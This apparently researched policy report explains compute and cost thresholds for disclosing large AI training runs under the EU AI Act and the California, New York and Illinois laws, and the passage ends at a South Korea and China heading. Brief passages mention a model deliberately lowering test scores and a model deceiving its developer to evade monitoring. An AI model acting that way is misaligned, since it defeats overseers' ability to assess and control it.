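# Disclosure thresholds for large AI training runs: binding and voluntary transparency regimes

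## What is a disclosure threshold for AI training, and what is it for?

A disclosure threshold is a level above which an AI developer is expected to disclose information about a training run or the resulting model. Lawmakers usually set it in computing operations and sometimes in money. Once a run crosses the threshold, a law requires the developer, or a voluntary code asks it, to notify an authority, publish a document or report incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, dates the first working example to October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25, ten times lower. President Trump revoked the American order on taking office in 2025, but the European threshold remains in place.

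*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields have used thresholds for decades. For example, the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and federal labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

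### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computing process that sets them. The computer passes data through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training begins with pre-training on a large, broad dataset. Developers then usually refine the model by fine-tuning (further training on narrower examples) and by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a numerical reward for good answers. Some rules count these later stages towards the size of the run, while others exclude them.

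Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has driven, whatever its speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the training compute.

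Written as exponents, the legal thresholds look closer together than they are. The table extends that example and Heim and Koessler's cost figures of $7 million and $70 million by simple multiplication.

| Training compute | Relative size | A100 chips at full speed for a week | Cost of chip time | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 | about 530 | about $70,000 | EU guidelines, as a mark of a general-purpose model |
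| 10^25 FLOP | 100 | about 53,000 | about $7 million | EU AI Act, as a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | about 530,000 | about $70 million | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |

Real runs never keep every chip at full speed, so the true chip counts are higher. The cost estimates are also too low, because they assume a low hourly rental price and leave out staff and all the experiments before the final run. For Gemini Ultra, a Google model that Heim and Koessler place above 10^25 operations, outside estimates of the development cost range from $70 million to $290 million.

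According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a one-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. 10^26 FLOP is about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold a year, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about twenty months of growth.

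### What developers disclose, and to whom

Disclosure rules cover three kinds of report that people often confuse. A run notification tells an authority that a training run is planned, under way or finished, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. A transparency report accompanies a released model and describes its uses, limits and risk tests. An incident report describes something that went wrong. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification, technical documentation and incident reporting as separate duties, and one can't replace another. If a company trains a model only for its own staff, there may be no release document, and a run notification is the authority's best chance of learning about the model. For incidents, the threshold determines only who has to report, and the harm itself triggers the report.

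Disclosure schemes also differ in who receives the information. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, while governments are short of staff. They make an exception for sensitive commercial information, which a developer can give to the government in confidence if the government keeps it safe. Details of a specific security flaw should go first to the companies that can repair it, and only later to a wider audience. Some schemes, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, give the public a general account and provide more detail to trusted bodies, including the developer's home government.

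Other states are a third possible audience for disclosures, though so far mostly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name compute thresholds. Two of those four would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^27. A stricter proposal would start monitoring at 10^22 and forbid anything above 10^24, a tenth of the size at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Under such a treaty, a state would read a rival's disclosures to check that the rival had stayed under the ceiling. That is a much more demanding use of the figure than a regulator's use of it to identify which companies to contact.

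### Binding rules, political commitments and voluntary codes

A binding rule is a legal duty whose breach an authority can penalise. The duty can take effect before the authority has the power to penalise breaches. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

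A politically binding commitment is one that states agree to treat as firm even though no court can enforce it. A government that breaks it loses trust and standing, and perhaps the other side's cooperation. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is probably too weak to count, because on regulation the signatories agreed only that they "should consider" a proportionate approach.

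A voluntary code is a set of commitments that a company or state can join or leave without legal penalty. Examples include the Seoul commitments and the promises the Biden administration secured from AI companies.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between a binding and a voluntary regime. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs the code and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get from proving compliance in other ways. It lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act's duties are equally binding on companies that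 don't sign.

The 10^23 threshold appears in the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding. But the guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, so developers have good reason to treat them as binding.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A trigger for run notification has to work before the model is finished, which rules out most alternatives to compute. A developer can test a model for dangerous skills only once it exists, and can learn how many people use it only after release. But a developer can estimate compute beforehand, because a large run takes months of planning and the chips have to be reserved in advance. According to the AI Act's preamble, quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

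Compute is also fairly easy to measure. It is a single number that can be compared across machines, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify the figure without seeing a developer's data or designs. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

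The most important and most disputed reason for basing thresholds on compute is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute in a training run and the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring more practical skill, though sometimes in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored. Either way, a developer can't fully predict what a run of record size will produce, which seems a decent argument for telling someone about it in advance. The correlation also makes the threshold hard to evade. A company that uses less compute to stay under it will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model, whereas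 it could easily lower a test score on purpose.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they can do so only once or twice a year. A threshold based on headcount would work poorly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies have modest headcounts, and that a headcount rule would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying the technology out. A fixed compute threshold will reach smaller firms over time, however, as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and at that pace a run that costs $70 million today would cost $7 million in seven years.

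### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the last is the loosest, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

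They therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse, and that more burdensome ones should wait for better evidence. A compute threshold should act as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions, such as tighter security, to start at the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

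The AI Act partly follows this design. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. Under *Recital 111*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. But the same presumption also triggers duties to reduce risk and secure the model, which on a plain reading goes further than Heim and Koessler's principle allows. They argue that the codes of practice should set how much each developer has to do, model by model.

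Some critics of compute as a measure still accept it as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues say that training compute should not serve alone and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may function best as a cheap first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) mainly criticizes thresholds for ignoring the computing a model does after training, but still calls them "a useful pre-screen". The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

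The argument for a compute threshold looks strong for disclosure in particular, because including a harmless model does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. A company whose harmless model is above the threshold fills in some forms, but if a dangerous model falls below it, the regulator may hear nothing until after release. The argument depends on compute still distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones well enough to be worth using, and critics doubt that it does.

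### What would count as success

Four measures can show whether one kind of regime works better than another.

- **Participation rate:** the share of those invited or obliged to report who submit anything at all.
- **Compliance rate:** the share of those covered who submit what the rule asks for, complete and on time.
- **Quality of content:** whether a reader learns anything from the submission. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of 2024, which scored 14 developers on what they publish, gave them an average of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce them.
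- **Change in behaviour:** whether the developer does anything differently because it has to report. Heim and Koessler expected this of Executive Order 14110, which required companies to share the results of safety tests without requiring the tests. A company with no results to share would look irresponsible, so it would probably run some.

The first two need a denominator, which is hard to establish for training runs. A voluntary code has a list of signatories, but the EU's list mixes developers of the largest models with many smaller companies to which the safety chapter does not apply, so the number of signatories shows little about participation among the developers who matter most. Under a binding rule that lets each company decide for itself whether it is covered, outsiders can't tell a breach from an honest belief that the rule doesn't apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier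 AI rule in New York where this discretion led to widespread "null compliance", and they note low reporting rates even under some mandatory systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines.

Even with good figures, comparing compliance rates under voluntary and binding regimes is misleading. Suppose that ten companies train models above some line, and that four of them would publish their safety tests whatever the rules were. If those four sign a voluntary code and keep to it, compliance is 100%, but the code has added nothing. Now suppose that a law covers all ten. The same four publish, three more do so reluctantly, and three send in something late or empty. Compliance is only 70%, but the public has seven sets of results instead of four. The code's rate is higher because the only companies that joined were already willing to publish. Similarly, the Index found that developers who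 release their models' parameters for anyone to download are also more open on average about how they built them, perhaps because those companies were already inclined to share.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Some companies sign a voluntary code because they expect a law, or because, as in the EU, a law already applies and signing is the easier way to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* records that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, but that is poor evidence of what they would do without a law. A fairer test would compare the same companies before and after a rule takes effect, or developers just above a threshold with those just below it. So few companies train at this scale that either test would rely on a handful of cases.

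## How are compute and cost counted against a threshold?

Developers have to estimate training compute because no meter records it directly. One standard method uses the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other uses the number of chips and the length of the run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both and let developers choose. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, doesn't specify a method.

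### Counting from the model and its data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

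For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a fifth of California's.

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above had a trillion total parameters and the developer multiplied by all of them, the result would be 9 × 10^25, five times too high.

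The formula also leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens in a long text. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. The gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

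A small model can use more compute than a large one if it trains on more data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens uses 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so only the smaller model exceeds 10^23.

### Counting from chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

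training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation. (The peak speed is the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100.) Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so:

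50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

The run is just over California's threshold. At 38% utilisation, the same chips running for the same 60 days would perform about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. The run reaches the threshold at about 39% utilisation. Stopping the original run about a day and a half early would also keep it under.

The European Commission expects a first estimate before the main pre-training run starts, when a developer can't yet know its utilisation to within a percentage point. In the example, utilisation between 20% and 60% gives compute estimates from 5.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. In practice the uncertainty is smaller, because a developer will have measured utilisation in trial runs. Breakdowns also add little uncertainty. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite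 an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%.

Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles it, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format used in the run. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues suggest that for models with one-bit numbers the 6 in the first formula could fall to as little as 0.16. But they get that figure by converting a saving in energy into a saving in operations, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule.

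### How much error is allowed

In a sample of 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. They specify the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in the body of their report, but the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower, in the annex. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

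Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. The chip-based estimate uses a utilisation figure, which engineers often calculate from the number of tokens the chips process per second and the operations each token should need. If they take the operations per token from the other method's formula, the two estimates will match even if that formula is wrong for the model.

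Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method for regulation because it is simple and doesn't expose a developer's designs or data. But it counts all the work the chips did, so a developer that wants to subtract work the rules exclude needs separate records of it.

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. The developer has to document its assumptions and, if it notifies the Commission, give the figure to two significant digits. A developer that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 could be using 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. The margin doesn't excuse a crossing that the developer knows about. A developer that starts below the threshold has to keep monitoring its total and notify the Commission if it learns that the model will cross. SB 53 has no stated margin.

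Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact counting method isn't critical because the largest runs are growing so fast. At fourfold growth a year, a 30% error equals only about ten weeks of growth. That seems right for a developer far above the threshold, but for one close to it, the error could determine whether the run crosses the threshold. The rules on what to include can also change that developer's total by much more than 30%.

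### Pricing a run

Some lawmakers have combined the compute threshold with a cost threshold. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the same two figures, but lawmakers later dropped the cost threshold.

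The 60-day run above uses 50,000 × 24 × 60 = 72 million chip-hours. Its cost depends on whose costs one counts. The table assumes that a chip with its share of servers and networking costs $40,000 and lasts four years, and that staffing costs $25 million.

| What the price includes | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental, higher price | $3.00 | $216 million | Yes |
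| Cloud rental, lower price | $2.00 | $144 million | Yes |
| The developer's own hardware, spread over its life | $1.14 | $82 million | No |
| The developer's own hardware plus staff | $1.49 | $107 million | Yes |

Erben and colleagues object to cost thresholds partly because there is no standard list of what belongs in the cost of training. SB 1047 would have avoided much of this problem by having developers use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they reasonably assessed it. Staff costs wouldn't have counted, and a company that owned its chips would have calculated the same cost as one that rented them. But cloud prices vary with the length and size of the contract, so "average" leaves some room for interpretation. The example run falls below $100 million at any price under $1.39 an hour.

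A cost threshold also exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite a rate at which a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a 10^26-operation run that costs $140 million today would cost about $77 million in two years. A law like SB 1047, with its $100 million threshold, would cover the first run and exempt the second, even though they are the same size. SB 1047 would also have raised that threshold with inflation, which widens the exemption. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to spare companies with modest budgets, but not if the aim is to learn about every model of a certain power, because some would go unreported.

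The early text of New York's RAISE Act also set a cost threshold for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's capability with far less compute. The text would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour per chip and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on the chips in the example. That is below even the EU's threshold, so the rule would have covered models that a compute threshold misses.

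### What counts as training

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model could finish pre-training at 8 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and cross it months later when the developer uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The European Commission applies a broader principle, counting all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

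| Work | SB 53 | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
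| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |
| Merging trained models | Not mentioned by name | Training compute of the merged models counts | Varies with the type of merger |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded if the teacher stays fixed |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, developers repeated it many times, and the research linking compute to performance dealt with pre-training. They acknowledged that work after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A year later, Heim's report with Erben and colleagues included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent around 20% of the compute for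 its R1 model on these stages, mostly to improve the model's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning raises the further question of whether to count the compute a model uses to produce answers for scoring, which can far exceed the compute used to learn from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. They would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would be much less useful for training another model. The Commission's principle seems to lead to the same answer. SB 53 includes "reinforcement learning" without separating the compute used to produce answers from the compute used to learn from them.

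The European Commission and its outside experts disagree about how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data (data produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for data that could be reused to train other models. They argue that a company that generates its own data shouldn't get a higher count than one that buys it, and that auditors would struggle to tell which data is synthetic. They concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

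The disagreement can determine whether the law applies. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model with 200 billion active parameters. It then has a model of the same size generate 5 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains the first model on it. The extra training uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the data uses another 2 × 10^24, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The total is 9.6 × 10^24 under the experts' rule, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but about 1.16 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule, which is above it. If the data were public, the Commission would exclude the compute used to generate it, and the model would fall below the threshold.

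The Commission excludes from a model's compute count experiments that only teach the researchers something, as well as safety tests and other evaluations. Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned experiments, which they compare to learning from earlier published work. The final model's count can therefore be much smaller than the developer's total compute use. The Commission also excludes recomputation, where chips repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Repeating a whole forward pass raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so a developer that forgot to subtract it could overstate its total by a third.

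Developers can merge several models into one by combining their parameters. The Commission counts the compute that went into all of them. Erben and colleagues would count any shared starting model once and add the compute used to train each version further. When a developer assembles separately trained models into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together. For ten such models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission's total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and theirs is 2 × 10^24. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that anyone was doing so.

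When a model is distilled from another, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the original "teacher" model from the distilled model's total. If the teacher's outputs are private synthetic data, the compute used to generate them should still count. This is usually a tiny fraction of the teacher's training compute, so a model distilled from a very large one can stay well below 10^25 FLOP.

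### The lower European threshold

For the 10^23 threshold, which marks a general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not this one.

Besides meeting the compute threshold, a model has to be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions is still exempt if it can do only a narrow job, as in the Commission's example of a 10^24 FLOP model that only transcribes speech. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

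The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, and raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines. It had based the lower figure partly on models that universities and non-profit groups trained for research, then decided that these weren't typical of the models the Act should cover. The 10^23 figure was still in use in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the compute threshold.

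### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In the first worked example, the original model used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. When it published the guidelines, it expected few companies to reach this threshold.

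If a company modifying a model doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, its limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. This is much stricter for very large models. If the original took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use nearly 3.7 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, but less than a tenth of that if it doesn't know. Developers that keep their training compute secret may therefore create extra duties for their customers.

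SB 53 treats these companies more leniently. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. SB 1047 had a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million of compute for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Suppose a company takes an open model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The company would be a provider under the Commission's guidelines, and SB 1047 would have covered the new model at any of the cloud prices above. Under SB 53 the company isn't a frontier developer, because only its own 4 × 10^25 operations count, not the model's total of 1.5 × 10^26.

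## What do the laws already passed require developers to disclose?

Of the laws passed so far, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell an authority about a particular training run before the model's release. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a threshold of 10^26 operations and much of their wording, but the fullest disclosures they require are due at release. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

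### The European Union

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP or of it becoming known that the model will. Developers will normally know in advance, because the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, so the notice should arrive at around the time the run begins. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which is mostly the compute estimate.

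The developer can use the same notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives one possible argument, that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The developer's duties still apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and they end only when the developer learns that the Commission has accepted its argument. A company that delays its risk assessment while it waits for the decision risks breaching those duties.

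If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. If the Commission designates a model for reasons other than compute, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

The notification duty has a gap for models that a company uses only internally. It applies to "providers", meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that trains a 10^26 FLOP model in Texas and uses it only for its own research might never become a provider. The Commission could argue that research on the next product is essential to providing it, but that argument seems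 weak.

Most of the other paperwork is not public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. Providers must also give a separate set of documents, without being asked, to companies that build the model into their own products. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both requirements unless the model is a systemic-risk model. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay.

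Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can now fine providers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, seems to have left the notification duty unchanged, since the Commission's marked-up text shows no changes in Article 52.

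### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to a frontier developer from the first day of training if the developer intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller company needs to include only seven items:

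- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

These disclosures include no safety findings, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

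The framework is a public document in which a large developer describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The framework also describes how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so each company sets its own threshold.

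Release means making a model available to a third party, but giving it to outside testers doesn't count. Internal use doesn't count either, but SB 53 covers it separately. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The clause doesn't require an assessment, but the developer's framework must cover how it assesses this risk and the developer must comply with that framework, so it will find it hard to claim that it has nothing to summarise.

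Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

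Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would break the law if it trained a model with 10^26 operations and published nothing, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for this.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the earlier text with language from California's law. The threshold, the $500 million revenue line, the framework, the transparency report and the quarterly summaries are nearly identical in the two laws.

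New York is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Developers need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can also make rules, including ones that add reporting duties. The Act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research.

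Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

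The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. Because the Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

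Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the company filings and whistleblower protections to 2027 and the framework and audits to 2028. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so these also seem to begin in 2027. A large developer would then have to summarise assessments that year under a framework Illinois doesn't require until 2028, though in practice it will already have one for California.

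### Does any state require notice of a run?

No state requires developers to give notice of a training run, though New York and Illinois come close. In both, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. If it develops the model there, it must file the statement before work begins, which resembles giving notice of a run.

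The disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The listed items don't include the model, the start of training or the amount of compute. The company renews the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or earlier if the details change or the model changes owner. Once it has filed, it can start further training runs without telling either state. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

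Regulators might be able to use this filing to require notice of individual training runs. Both laws require the statement to contain all the information that the state office requests, and New York's office also has general rulemaking power. A rule requiring the size and start date of each planned run would probably be consistent with the laws' text, although a developer could argue in court that the office cannot require more than the listed items.

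The internal-use summaries are the other way a state can learn about an unreleased model, but they depend on the company using the model and assessing the risk. They don't cover training runs still in progress or finished models that nobody uses.

The state laws also don't require developers to publish training compute. A transparency report doesn't have to mention that the model used more than 10^26 operations, so a reader can't tell whether the law required the company to publish it. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed, which should help readers estimate participation rates. But unlike the EU's list, these will name companies rather than models, and they will omit any company that wrongly believes it is exempt. California may eventually improve on this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions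 every year, with the aim of letting outsiders verify coverage.

### South Korea and China

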